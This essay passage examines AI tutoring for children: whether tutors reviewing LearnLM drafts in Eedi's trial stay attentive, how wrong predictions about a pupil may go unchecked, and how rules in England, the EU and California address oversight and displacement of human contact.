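A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewer has stopped reading closely. Eedi's trial can't fully separate these explanations. Tutors later reviewed the messages they had edited and found five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM had told a pupil who chose "impossible" that he had chosen "certain". Any errors that tutors missed through habit would be in the 2,691 drafts they approved unchanged, which do not appear to have had the same check.

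Close reading is also harder to keep up when errors are rare. If only about one draft in 700 is wrong, a tutor who handles 330 an hour will meet a mistake roughly every two hours. Tutors also came to like the drafts, and one said she was disappointed when a session came without them. This may be a fair judgment of the drafts' quality, but it could also lead tutors to trust them out of habit.

The tool's design could help tutors review drafts more carefully. As SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* points out, LearnLM gave tutors one draft to approve, while Tutor CoPilot gave them three suggestions to choose from. Choosing requires some thought about the pupil, whereas a tutor can send a single draft with one click. Nobody has compared the two designs directly. A company could also insert a few deliberately wrong drafts, count the ones tutors approve, and block them before they reach pupils.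 This would measure tutors' attention far better than the approval rate does.

### Reviewing judgments about a child

AI learning devices also assess children, and these assessments can be harder to review than messages. Eedi's software predicted each pupil's score on the current quiz. If the prediction was below 50%, the software sent LearnLM a prompt saying that the pupil would "really struggle", with an instruction to use brief, simple language. A pupil predicted to score 80% got help with more advanced ideas.

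Suppose the prediction is wrong about a girl who had a bad week. LearnLM drafts a short, simple message, and the tutor approves it because it is correct. Over a term, she might see many such messages and few hard questions. Reviewing messages one at a time can't catch this kind of error, because it lies in the pattern across messages.

Someone checking the judgment itself needs evidence the software didn't have. A teacher could give the girl a harder problem on paper and ask her to talk through it. Checking an app's report on a toddler's language, or a practice program's estimate that a boy has mastered fractions, also takes outside evidence. Unlike approving messages, this review brings an adult and a child together, so it can protect contact as well as accuracy. It is also slower, so a busy school has a reason to accept the software's assessment without checking it.

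### What the rules require

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets product safety standards for companies that supply AI to schools and colleges. The first version, published in January 2025, covered matters such as filtering, monitoring and privacy. On 19 January 2026, the department added standards on cognitive development and on emotional and social development. According to the law firm Stone King (2026), the cognitive standards respond to "cognitive offload", the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. The standards are guidance, not legislation, although the education minister Olivia Bailey has called them safeguards that developers "must meet".

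England's standards therefore go beyond harmful content. They address over-reliance and, by covering social development, come close to addressing displacement. But because they apply to products, they can affect how a chatbot answers a lonely pupil but not whether the school keeps its teaching assistant. In *Schools*, Bailey (2026) summarised for Parliament the government's policy position on staffing, which is that AI should enhance high-quality teaching and not replace it. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports on the companies chosen in June 2026 to develop England's AI tutors. These companies could follow every product standard, and schools might still use the tutors to replace staff.

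The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if schools use it to decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, detect cheating in tests or evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. Adaptive practice programs in schools could well fall under that last category, but the education rules do not cover a talking toy at home. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and override them, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. Schools that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

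As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The duties protect children from wrong decisions but do not require anyone to talk with the child. A school could comply by having an official review scores in an office. The Act may preserve some contact by accident through its ban, in force since 2 February 2025, on AI that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. People therefore still have to notice when a pupil looks upset.

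California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That could include a talking toy that remembers a child, but probably not a tutor that discusses only fractions. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

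Most of these requirements concern harmful content and deception. Only the break reminder addresses displacement, and it does so weakly, because most children would never see it at the hour or so a day that young AI users report. Another California proposal, Senate Bill 867, was introduced in January 2026 and would ban toys with companion chatbots for four years. A ban would stop these toys from displacing parents and playmates, but it would also remove any conversation families have around them, and no one has yet measured which effect is larger.

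None of these texts requires a company or a school to find out whether children's contact with people has fallen. Part of the reason is that lost contact is hard to inspect. An inspector can read a transcript to check whether a chatbot said something harmful, but there is no record of the conversations a child didn't have with her teacher. Lawmakers also have little research to draw on. In a November 2026 update of Stanford's evidence review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 strong causal studies of AI in education, up from 20 in March. The March review had found that effects on children's emotional and social development were largely unexamined.

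A rule aimed at displacement would probably have to apply to schools rather than products. A government could require any school that buys AI tutoring with public money to report how many hours its pupils spent with human tutors and support staff in the year before the purchase and in each year after. These figures would show whether that time fell once the software arrived, but not whether a teacher still in the room had stopped talking to the quiet pupils.
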